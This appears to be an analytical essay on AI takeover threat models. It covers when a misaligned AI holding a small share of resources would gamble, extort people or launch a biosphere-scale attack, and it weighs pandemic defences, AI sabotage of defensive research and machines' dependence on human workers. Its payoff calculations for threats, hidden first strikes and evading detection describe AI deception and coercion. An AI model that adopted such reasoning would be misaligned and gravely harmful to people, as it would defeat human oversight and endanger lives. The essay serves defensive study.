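Christiano's eighth exception covers a party that is more willing than others to risk destroying the world. Such a party can benefit without threatening anyone, because it takes dangerous opportunities that others pass up and sometimes succeeds. He considers this exception minor. One consideration in his favour is that an AI with long-term plans also needs a future in which to carry them out, and a ruined world may be useless even for a goal like making paperclips.

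That consideration is weaker for a small holder. Imagine a project with a 40% chance of destroying everything and a 60% chance of doubling the AI's share from 1% to 2%. The AI's expected share would rise to 1.2%, so an AI that cared only about that number would go ahead, even though people's expected share would fall from 99% to under 59%. The AI can value the future as much as anyone does and still take the gamble, because so little of that future belongs to it.

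Dai constructed a small game to show how willingness to run risks can win without anyone actually running them. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and their payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

In a game between two players, A prefers to win but would be fairly content if B won, while B gets nothing if A wins. A moves first and has three options. It can pass, surrender and let B win, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

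We can solve the game by working backward from B's turn. B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so it will press. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, compared with 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button itself and a certain 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button.

B can hurt A because A cares about avoiding ruin even when it loses. If A valued B's victory at 0, as B values A's victory, A would press the button and B would end up with nothing. A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8. Someone who minds defeat slightly more than Dai's A does will fight, at a 40% risk to both sides.

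A surrenders only when the chance of ruin from pressing the button is between one in three and one in two. If the chance is lower, A does better by pressing first. If it is higher, B would rather pass than press, so A can safely pass too, and neither side uses the button.

Ruin is equally bad for both players in this game, so B's advantage comes from a difference in values, not in physical vulnerability. To add unequal vulnerability, suppose ruin still gives A nothing but gives B a payoff of 1, as it might if the disaster killed people and left most machines working. B would now press at any risk of ruin below 75%, and A would surrender whenever the risk was between about 33% and 75%. If ruin were worth 1.5 to B, half as much as winning, B would press at any risk short of certainty. Unequal vulnerability therefore widens the range of risks B can use to threaten an opponent whose values already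 make it reluctant to fight.

### Whether the AI would carry out its threat

Strategists call a threat credible if the party making it would want to carry it out after a refusal. An AI that a plague could not hurt can meet this condition much more easily than a government can. But the AI would still want something from the people it threatens, and dead people cannot pay, trade or work. It could also respond to a refusal by doing nothing and asking again later, which would be impossible if it had killed everyone it could ask.

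Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to AI. Fighting destroys resources, so some peaceful bargain should leave both sides better off than war. Wars happen when the sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. The second problem is especially hard for an extorter, because it has to make people believe both a threat to attack and a promise not to attack if they comply.

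Let s be what the AI has in peace, t the extra share it demands, and W what it could expect from attacking, which was p(1 − d) in the earlier model. The AI would carry out its threat after a refusal only if

W > s.

It would keep the peace after being paid only if

s + t > W.

Suppose an AI with a 1% share could launch an attack that has a one-in-five chance of success. A successful attack would destroy 10% of the prize and leave the AI with the rest. Attacking is then worth an average of 18% to the AI, so people should take the threat seriously. The AI would do better by attacking unless it got at least 17 more points. If a failed attack would do people no harm and leave them with everything, they could expect 80% by refusing, so they should be willing to give up as much as 19 of their 99 points. A deal is therefore possible between 17 and 19 points. People who also counted the deaths in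 a successful attack would be willing to give up considerably more than 19.

If the chance of success were only 0.5%, attacking would be worth 0.45%, less than the AI already has. Its threat would be a bluff unless it could commit in advance to carrying it out. People might give in anyway, because they can't see W. Goldstein expects this uncertainty to make war more likely, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war against an AI. The AI could try to prove what it can do, but people would also learn from a convincing demonstration what they needed to defend against.

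A threat of limited harm is easier to believe because it leaves people alive to comply, but keeping the harm limited is difficult. Goldstein notes that human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, and that an AI may have neither. If the two sides have nothing similar to spare, they may find it hard to agree on where to stop.

### How people might answer

One response is to refuse every threat. If the AI knows that people will never give in, it gains nothing by threatening them. This works against an AI that would rather not attack, but not when W is greater than s, because the AI then has its own reasons to attack and refusing only removes the alternative to attacking.

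Refusal also requires a great many governments to hold firm. Suppose people believe the AI will carry out its threat with probability q, and that they will lose all of their 99% if it does. Conceding an even split reduces their share by 49 points, so they should refuse unless q is above about 49%. A demand for 5 points is worth conceding if q is above about 5%. A modest extorter is therefore harder to resist than Christiano's ambitious one, and it would still increase its share from 1% to 6%.

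The AI keeps its weapon after the first concession, so it can make more demands. If each demand took 5% of whatever people had left, they would lose their majority at the fourteenth. Each concession might also make the next demand harder to refuse. Goldstein describes this kind of shift in power as a common cause of war, because the declining side has a reason to fight before its position gets worse. This gives people a good reason to resist early, but conceding could still be rational if it gave them time to protect themselves. An AI that expected this might forbid the protection, or attack before it was ready.

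Rival extorters would make everybody worse off, including the first extorter. If two unrelated AIs and humanity could each destroy everything, Kohlberg and Neyman's solution for many players would give each of them a third. The first AI's share would fall from a half to a third, so it would have a strong interest in stopping others from acquiring the same weapon and might even help people stop them. But this would hardly reassure people, since their protection against the second extorter would come from the first. People also have a reason to refuse the first demand, whoever makes it, because giving in would teach other AIs that extortion works.

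For a cautious AI, the strongest objection is probably that making a demand reveals its existence. It can hide and grow until then, but afterwards the whole majority has a reason to hunt it. Larger demands also make it harder to stay anonymous. Somebody might pay a ransom to an unknown party, but nobody can hand over half the world's future without learning a great deal about the recipient.

Suppose people would find and disable an AI 40% of the time after it made a demand, and would otherwise concede half. The demand is then worth 30%. A silent attack with a 30% chance of success and 10% damage is worth 27%, so the AI does better with the demand. If people improve their search and catch the AI half the time, the demand is worth only 25%, and the silent attack becomes the better choice. Better policing could therefore replace extortion with an attack, unless it also lowered the attack's chance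 of success.

### What the small holder needs

None of this works for an AI that has only money. One per cent of the world's annual output is roughly a trillion dollars, more than most governments spend, but no sum automatically buys the ability to harm people worldwide. Leverage depends on that ability, whereas the share of resources in Christiano's example measures general economic weight. A party with far less than 1% would have more leverage than a trillion-dollar holder if only the smaller party had the ability.

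Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The AIs must also make decisions together well enough to gather the power to compete with states. They wouldn't need a government for this, because a single very capable system, a swarm of copies or a large company run by AIs might do it.

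A small holder could turn a threat into influence with less total power than Goldstein has in mind. It would still have to be able to plan and carry out an attack through people or machines in the physical world, which is where Cross and Carus saw the greatest practical difficulty. It would also have to avoid discovery during the preparation, when it would be weakest. To make the threat credible, it would need to keep running after the attack, or care little whether it did.

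Of the three strategies, only a hidden first strike needs all of these abilities, because a failed attack may expose the attacker, and after a successful one the attacker must maintain itself. A gambler needs only access to something dangerous and little to lose. An extorter might need least of all, because a convincing bluff could be enough if people can't tell a real capability from a pretended one. An AI hiding on a few computers could attempt a bluff long before it could carry out an attack, though it would risk discovery.

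## The view that people can be protected well enough to deter attack

A biosphere-scale attack is a poor gamble if it would probably fail. Vitalik Buterin based his case for protecting people on this point. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, an American company competing with China deploys AI systems that secretly have their own goals, and the government comes to trust and depend on them. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and keeps building.

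In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that only one side in the scenario seems to benefit from the new technology, leaving aside when such an AI might exist and whether it would be dangerous by default. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are no harder to infect than they are now. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

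He has three kinds of protection in mind. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light would remove pathogens from indoor air. With sensors, people would learn within hours that they were infected, and could detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. General treatments to strengthen the immune system would make infection less likely after exposure, and he expects them to be safer and easier to make locally than Covid vaccines. People could install much of this without knowing which disease was coming.

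Buterin thinks a biological war would be extremely dangerous for people whatever they did, unless they could move their minds into robots. But he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI "that already occupies a powerful position in the world". Such an AI has a great deal to lose, so it should attack only if it expects a quick and complete victory.

The plan has three preconditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must control physical security, and the attacking AI must not control all of those authorities. The attacker must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

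Buterin thinks local control depends on whether governments all rely on one supplier or choose a mixture of local and open-source systems. He is more hopeful about hacking, though he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. Attackers with a superhuman bug-finder would do well at first, but developers with similar tools could eventually find the flaws before releasing their software. He expects bugs to survive in programs whose purpose is hard to specify and in programs that nobody needs to be secure, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive fall into neither group. He would protect people against persuasion by giving them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. If time were short, equipping politicians, civil servants and some programmers might be enough.

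He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover radically unfamiliar synthetic organisms or insect-sized killer drones, both of which the scenario's authors expect to be possible. He thinks neither could produce the sudden victory in the scenario. He doesn't discuss attacks on the atmosphere or on crops. He also calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as if they were nearly certain.

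### How far transmission would have to fall

The reproduction number is the average number of people that one infected person infects. Epidemiologists call it R0 when nobody in the population is immune. At 2.5, one case leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection. At 0.9, ten cases lead to nine, those nine lead to about eight, and the outbreak dies out. Protection therefore has to bring the number below 1.

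Buterin suggests that transmission could fall by a factor of 4 with better air, by a factor of 3 if infected people were told immediately so they could isolate, and by a factor of 1.5 with stronger immunity. These multiply to 18. He puts the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Measles has an R0 usually estimated at 12 to 18, which makes it one of the most contagious diseases known. The table shows what that number would fall to with protection.

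| Combined reduction | If R0 is 12 | If R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 times | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A tenfold reduction would not stop measles from spreading in a population without immunity. A standard formula gives the share z of people who are eventually infected, assuming they mix evenly and don't change their behaviour:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the reproduction number after protection. With R at 1.2 about 31% would catch the disease, and with R at 1.8 about 73% would. Buterin's claim about measles therefore needs the upper part of his own range. His figures leave much more room against a disease with an R0 of 2.5, which even a threefold reduction would stop. But an engineered disease might be more contagious than that.

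Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure applies to nearly all transmission. Even perfect air cleaning can cut transmission fourfold only if at least three quarters of infections would otherwise happen in the rooms that have it. If the equipment prevents only 80% of infections in those rooms, the rooms have to account for about 94% of all transmission. That would be hard to achieve without putting equipment in people's homes.

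### Cleaner indoor air

Germicidal ultraviolet light kills airborne viruses and bacteria very effectively in laboratories. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that it can reduce the spread of airborne disease by 30% to 75%, with considerable uncertainty about its effect in ordinary buildings. Buterin's factor of 4 is a 75% reduction, the top of that range.

Trials in care homes have found much less, or have been too weak to settle the matter. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, report a randomised trial in four Australian homes that ended in 2023. They divided each home into two zones and ran the lamps in the common areas of one zone at a time, swapping zones over seven cycles. The zones averaged 3.81 respiratory infections per cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. This 9% reduction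 could be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in infections per week.

These results fall far short of a fourfold reduction, though the trial didn't directly test for one. The residents' own rooms had no lamps, and staff and visitors could bring in infections from outside. If a whole city cleaned its air, fewer of them would arrive infected.

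Portable air filters did no better in a British trial of 95 care homes with more than 1,100 residents, which found no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections. In the CIDRAP News article *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, air-quality scientists said the filters were too small and often not running. A home could count as compliant if it used them 20% of the time. Two of the scientists calculated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour, while official American advice is five times. This is a fair criticism of the trial as a test of filtration, but filters could also go unused under Buterin's plan, because many other buildings would have noisy equipment and busy staff too.

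Far-UVC is a newer form of germicidal light, at wavelengths that appear to be safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, so it can shine on a whole room while people are in it. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes. A home with the lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than homes without them, after adjustment for age. A home that also had lamps in the bedrooms should have done at least as well, but it had only 31% fewer, with a margin of error from 77% fewer to about twice as many. The researchers did not assign homes at random, they tested each lamp arrangement in only one home, and their affiliations include the company that made the lamps. They call the results preliminary.

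A French trial may give a clearer answer about conventional ultraviolet devices. Its published protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. The second winter of testing is due to end in April 2026. Every device is switched on, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so residents and staff can't tell which ones work.

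Better lamps would still have to be installed widely. *Blueprint final report* describes simulations of far-UVC in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, with none in homes. For a disease like influenza, with an R0 of 1.5, lamps that were 80% effective could prevent an epidemic if they covered at least 60% of the floor area and were installed in the riskiest places first. For a disease with an R0 of 2.5, 80% coverage with the same lamps did not prevent an epidemic, although it could cut the peak by up to about 60%. When lamps were placed at random and covered 10% of the floor area, total infections fell by about 7% for the first disease and 1% or 2% for the second.

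Current coverage is far below even the lowest of these figures. *Protecting against vital worker shortages* describes germicidal light in workplaces as close to nonexistent. Far-UVC is getting cheaper but still costs much more than conventional ultraviolet systems. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity published its plan for the technology in March 2025. At that point, as it explained in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), researchers still had to work out effective doses, finish studying the biological and chemical effects, and run large randomised trials.

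### Finding an outbreak early

Most laboratory tests look for known diseases. A monitoring system can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search the results for anything suspicious. This "pathogen-agnostic" monitoring is probably the part of Buterin's plan that has advanced most since he wrote it.

CASPER, a network of American laboratories, sequences genetic material in sewage to look for pathogens. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples collected by the network from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit member of the network, described a measles detection that came from a single case among more than a million people. The network has since found measles 21 times, but nobody knows how often it missed the disease. SecureBio also runs a programme in Boston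 that has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs. It uses AI models to check suspicious sequences, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

The network's best time from taking a sample to telling health officials is seven days, achieved in March 2026. SecureBio thinks it could reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. In an outbreak where cases double every three days, they would grow about fivefold during a seven-day delay, compared with twofold during a three-day delay.

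Other countries are at an earlier stage. In August 2025, the UK Health Security Agency announced a project to develop wastewater monitoring for a range of emerging diseases (UKHSA, 2025). Attackers with global reach could start an outbreak far from any monitored city, but they would find it harder to keep a worldwide outbreak from reaching any of these cities.

None of this provides Buterin's factor of 3, because he assumes that infected people learn at once that they need to isolate. A sewage sample can show that somebody in a city is ill, but it can't identify the person. Officials would still have to develop a test, get it to people and persuade those who tested positive to stay at home. But monitoring makes a long, undetected spread less likely, so people could put on respirators and keep their distance while most of them were still healthy.

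### Respirators, shelters and food

Reusable rubber respirators have the clearest case of these defences because they are cheap and already exist. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for surviving catastrophic pandemics, rates the protection from a disposable N95 mask at about 10 to 100 and from a reusable half-face respirator at about 100 to more than 1,000. A rating of 100 means the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles. A reusable one costs about $20 to $80. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants, told 80,000 Hours that he could wear one for six months without changing the filters and that a government could store one for 20 years.

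Those ratings apply only while people wear the respirators properly. Someone who wears one with a rating of 100 during 80% of their exposure to a disease cuts the particles they inhale by a factor of about 5. At 95% of exposure, the factor is about 17. In both cases, wearing the respirator more consistently would help far more than buying a better model. People still have to eat, sleep and live with their families, so clean air at home would be useful even to someone with an excellent respirator.

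The workers who run power, water, food and health services need protection most urgently, since everyone else depends on them. ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people in global disasters, cites an analysis finding that disposable N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. ALLFED also warns that absent workers could cripple vital industries even if their equipment was undamaged. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* that inadequate stockpiles left millions of workers short of protection in 2020.

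In *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that the American government start a stockpile with 200,000 reusable respirators, about one for every 1,700 Americans, for about $10 million, or $50 each. The centre's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) was still arguing for adding them to the national stockpile. At the same price, one for every person in the world would cost about $400 billion before distribution, spare filters and training. That is less than 0.5 per cent of annual world output, so cost isn't the main obstacle.

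Shelters offer more complete protection to far fewer people. A sealed shelter with its own air, water, power and food could protect its occupants from disease and, for a while, from an unbreathable atmosphere. But people have to be inside before the danger arrives, and they need a world they can return to. A commenter under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin argued that a dominant AI could ignore a few survivors underground, because they would expose themselves as soon as they tried to rebuild. Survivors would be a bigger problem for an AI with 1% of the world's resources and no army to guard the rest.

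Stored food is the main protection against attacks on crops. A bare ration of 2,100 calories a day takes about 600 grams of dry grain, or roughly 220 kilograms per person per year. Feeding eight billion people for a year would take about 1.75 billion tonnes, more than half of the world's annual grain harvest. At an illustrative price of $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $440 billion before storage and transport. Rationing and surviving harvests could reduce the amount people needed to store, but a stockpile would only feed them until it ran out, so they would still have to restore production or find other food.

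| Protection | State of it in 2025–2026 | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and germicidal light | Mixed trials, with very few lamps in workplaces | Loss of breathable air, crop failure, disease caught outdoors or in untreated rooms |
| Untargeted monitoring | 27 American sites in CASPER's published data, seven days at best | It warns people but stops no attack by itself |
| Reusable respirators | $20 to $80 each, with advocates still calling for a national stockpile | Loss of oxygen, hunger, disease that doesn't spread through the air |
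| Shelters | Protection for small groups | Everyone outside |
| Stored food | Roughly $55 of grain per person per year at the price above | Disease and loss of breathable air |

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied to Buterin in July 2025 in comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including a biological attack, if a friendly AI of similar ability helped. His scenario has no such AI, because the leading companies have already absorbed or crushed their rivals and all the best systems are unaligned. People could ask those systems to design protective equipment, but the systems would sabotage whatever threatened their plans.

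The alignment researcher Abram Demski similarly objected that an alliance of the best AIs could decline to produce a crucial defence or produce a bad version of it. He doubted that more competition between companies would help much, because hundreds of them might still train their systems on similar data with similar methods. He also thought a superhuman AI would probably find a better way to kill people than any that Buterin could prepare for. This last point is hard to test, and it would count equally against every defence.

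Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, asked how the AIs could withhold good defences without being caught. He suggested having an AI list the 50 most promising projects while human experts made their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble and that it might not help.

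Kokotajlo replied that the warning would be too ambiguous, because an AI could work on many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. People who worry about OpenAI's power, he said, can similarly name reforms the company hasn't made, but they can't agree that this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison understated developers' power over their own AI. He likened that power to combined pressure on OpenAI from the government and most of civil society. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't.

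The outcome therefore depends on whether anyone with authority becomes suspicious in time. Davidson's test could catch clumsy sabotage, but it works only for ideas that human experts can come up with and judge for themselves. Respirators, filters and grain stores easily meet that condition, because people can make and check them without a superhuman AI. Stocks that people build before such an AI exists are also much harder for it to sabotage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, was sceptical that people would build these defences. He pointed out that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster, and the state of the respirator stockpile suggests he has a point.

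Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how large a lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind an unaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought six months would be manageable because installing equipment and preparing a takeover would both take years.

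Buterin explained part of this problem in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays constant. If growth speeds up, the ratio grows. When capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and even a three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable. But a lead in research takes time to become a lead in factories or weapons, so the delays Davidson describes could still give the defenders time.

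Even successful protection might not be enough against the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he described. But he argued that France, for example, would have to defeat robot armies built in the United States and China as well as secure its computers and power lines. Finnveden suggested having different AI systems run different military units, but he worried that they might all be unaligned and join forces. Davidson answered that one of them might side with people in return for something.

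Most of these objections are weaker in Christiano's 1% setting, where people have trustworthy AIs to design defences and factories to build them. People may still neglect this work, especially if the small holder is hidden and the danger seems remote.

### Whether a small holder would be deterred

The same setting weakens Buterin's deterrent, because a small holder has little to lose. In the earlier model of stake and exposure, an AI with 80% of the world needs about an 89% chance of success to justify an attack that would destroy 10% of the prize. Defences that reduced the chance of success from 95% to 70% would deter that AI but not the small holder, whose threshold is 1.1%.

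Both thresholds assume that the AI loses everything if its attack fails. If the powerful AI could fail, fight on and still expect to keep 75% of the world, it would attack at any chance of success above about 33%. Kokotajlo's point about armies matters for deterrence because the prospect of partial failure deters an attacker only if enough people would survive, with enough power, to inflict serious losses on it.

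Protection is more useful against a small holder than the 1.1% threshold suggests, because the attack is only the first step towards taking over. Suppose an attack on undefended people has a 90% chance of crippling them, and the AI then has a 5% chance of defeating the survivors and their machines. Its overall chance of success is 4.5%, which is above the threshold, so it gains by attacking. If better defences cut the chance of crippling people to 20%, the overall chance falls to 1%, just below the threshold. The survivors would probably also be stronger, which would make them harder to defeat. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how imperfect protection could deter a small holder that also lacked the means to defeat the survivors.

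An untraceable attack is harder to deter, since the AI could fail and keep what it had, but preparing the attack would still use some resources. With a 0.5% chance of success and 10% damage, the attempt would be worth about 0.45% of the world's resources, or nearly half of what the small holder owns. If better protection reduced the chance to 0.1%, the attempt would be worth about 0.09%, and the AI would give up the plan if preparing it took more than a tenth of its holdings.

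Protection also reduces what an AI can gain from extortion. In the earlier bargaining example, protection that reduced the threatened damage from half of what people had to a tenth would cut the AI's share from about 26% to about 6%. People would still have reason to concede something, but refusing would be much less dangerous. They would also be safer if the AI attacked anyway, since a respirator works equally well whether or not the attacker has anything to lose.

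## The view that machines depend on people and would not survive the attack

Filters, respirators and stored food make an attack less likely to succeed. Some writers think that even a successful attack would be a disaster for the AI, because its hardware would stop without people to power, cool and repair it. Christiano acknowledged this possibility when he said that reliance on complex infrastructure might be the greater liability.

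Yudkowsky has written that losing to a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, replies that an AI that did this in something like today's economy would destroy itself too. People run the power stations and replace the many parts that break, and other people make those parts. GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps around the world and a few key companies at each. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

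The group accepts that an AI might work out how to do all this. But it would have to practise before it could be confident, and people would probably notice. It is hard to tell whether a clever AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to see that it is making its own chips or running its own grid. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough, since nearly everyone has such hands and very few people can run a chip factory.

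The essay *One does not simply replace the humans* puts more emphasis on secrecy. An AI would have to replace the people who manage its machines and the people who run the grid without revealing what it was doing. Until then, a nuclear war would wreck the systems it runs on, and a plague that killed everyone would leave it unable to act in the physical world.

Another version comes from a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast, who argued that present and near-future AI cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably come before AI that can. If civilisation collapsed in between, on this argument, the AI would die out and some people would survive. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to extract this and other arguments about AI from the podcast's interviews.

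Only that guest made this argument, though the researchers catalogued dozens of lines of reasoning about extinction. Two other guests claimed nearly the opposite, that machines will outlast biological humans because they can hibernate and repair themselves. Both claims could be true, because the first is about the next few decades and the second is about cosmic timescales. Truong and colleagues found that disagreements over extinction start from forecasts and beliefs about causes more often than from values. This disagreement fits that pattern, since the two sides could agree on everything else and still differ over whether machines will become highly intelligent or self-sufficient first.

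The survival of some people would be little comfort, because billions could die before the AI broke down. A scientist at the research organisation RAND wrote in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. Even if that is right, deaths on that scale could still occur. The prospect of a breakdown would protect people only if the AI foresaw it, cared about it and held back.

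### What would fail, and when

Whether machines would survive the attack depends a lot on how many people stop working and for how long. In the mid-2000s, American government plans for pandemic influenza assumed that absences might reach 40% in the worst weeks of an outbreak. An employer can get through a few weeks like that by postponing maintenance, training and construction. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had a few dozen staff live at its control centres so that they would not catch Covid, and the state kept its electricity. This is good evidence that a grid can cope with a temporary shortage of workers, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a permanent one, because the plans relied on absent workers coming back and on suppliers elsewhere staying open.

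If nearly everyone stopped working at once, power would probably be the first serious problem. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second. Software does much of this, but people deliver fuel, decide what to restart after a fault and repair broken lines. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended. Guesses in online debates range from less than two weeks to several months.

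Recovery from large blackouts depends on people. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power in April 2025, engineers restored most of it within a day. Hurricane Maria did more physical damage to Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and reconnecting the last customers took about 11 months, even with crews and equipment from the US mainland. Without crews, neither blackout would have ended, so an ordinary fault that staff could fix in an afternoon might permanently shut down an AI that relied on the grid.

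Data centres have backup generators, typically with enough diesel for a day or two at full load. An AI could make the fuel last longer by switching machines off. If it ran 1% of them and the generators burned fuel at 1% of the full-load rate, two days' supply would last 200 days. In practice it would run out sooner, because generators are less efficient at low load and diesel deteriorates in storage. Switching machines off would also help with cooling. A hall full of busy processors can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling, and the computers then shut themselves down to avoid damage, but a few machines in a large hall give off little heat.

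Broken parts would matter over a longer period. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. If each fault had destroyed a GPU, about 9% would be lost each year, and half would be gone after roughly seven years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a restart or a minor repair clears some faults, but it is close to the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for a GPU's life.

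The end of chip production would therefore be the last of these failures to matter and the hardest to reverse. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first large factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, after bringing in experienced workers from Taiwan. It had money, customers, working suppliers and a proven design to copy. An AI in a ruined world might have the design but would lack the rest.

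These estimates suggest that a large AI spread across many data centres would lose most of its computing power within days or months, though a small one might last much longer. A commenter under the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the post leaves out obvious partial remedies because it was not written from the viewpoint of an AI trying to solve these problems.

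In one thought experiment from the wider debate, everybody dies, and a single AI as able as a brilliant scientist is left running on one chip, with two robots that it controls remotely and a solar panel, so it doesn't need the grid. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts, which speeds up the work.

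Replacing lost chip factories looks much less urgent for an AI of this kind, which is used to running on little hardware, than for a dominant AI that needs all the surviving hardware. Suppose that a million GPUs survive and the AI runs only a thousand. If 9% of those failed each year, it would need 90 replacements a year, and the spares would last about 11,000 years if they didn't degrade in storage. They would corrode or fail long before that, but probably not within a decade.

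The thought experiment's weak point is the two robots, which have to move through rubble, recognise useful parts, remove them intact, connect them and repair each other. If they can do all that, the AI is already close to being self-sufficient, but otherwise it will stop working when some minor part comes loose.

### Damage that would reach the machines too

Some attacks on the biosphere would harm machines directly as well as through the loss of workers.

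| Harm | Direct effect on machines | Effect through the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal disease | None | Loss of workers within weeks or months |
| Loss of breathable air | Engines and power stations that burn fuel stop | Loss of workers at once |
| Weaker sunlight | Less solar power, partly offset by easier cooling | Hunger over months as harvests fail |
| Extreme heat | Cooling systems strain or fail while demand for power rises | Outdoor repairs become dangerous |
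| Crop failure | None | Workers go hungry, leave or fight |

Computers don't need oxygen to run, but losing it from the atmosphere would cut off much of their power supply. Coal, gas and oil need oxygen to burn, and they produce nearly 60% of the world's electricity. Diesel backup generators would stop as well. Nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants don't depend on combustion.

Solar panels produce electricity roughly in proportion to the light that reaches them. In early September 2020, when thick wildfire smoke covered California, solar generation there fell nearly 30% below its July average, though shorter days explain part of the drop. Solar power now provides about 7% of the world's electricity, so a sky dim enough to halve it would reduce the total supply by only 3 or 4%. But the AI in the thought experiment has a solar panel so that it can do without the grid, which would leave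 it badly exposed to the loss of sunlight.

Heat has already shut down data centres that had engineers available and a working grid. Cooling failures disrupted Google and Oracle facilities in London on the day in July 2022 when temperatures in Britain first passed 40°C. An unattended data centre would have a smaller margin for such failures, although it could reduce the risk by doing less work.

Disease and crop failure do not directly damage machines, but as long as an AI's machines need a large workforce, a disease that killed the workers would also disable the AI. Because of this dependence, almost any biosphere-scale attack would harm an AI today. Once robots could do the workers' jobs, an AI that chose its attack carefully might suffer almost no harm.

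### How close machines are to self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency means that AI systems can power, repair and replace their own hardware without human labour. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 4.6 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, with over half a million installed that year. Most repeat fixed movements in places that people have arranged for them, and people set them up, supply them and repair them. An AI with millions of such robots could still be unable to replace a failed cable in a hard-to-reach place.

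Humanoid robots are meant to handle less orderly places. The American company Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 11 months. This is the company's own account of a single repetitive task. The robots' forearms failed most often, and human engineers had to repair and redesign them. The trial shows that such robots can do useful factory work for months, but that is still far from maintaining other robots.

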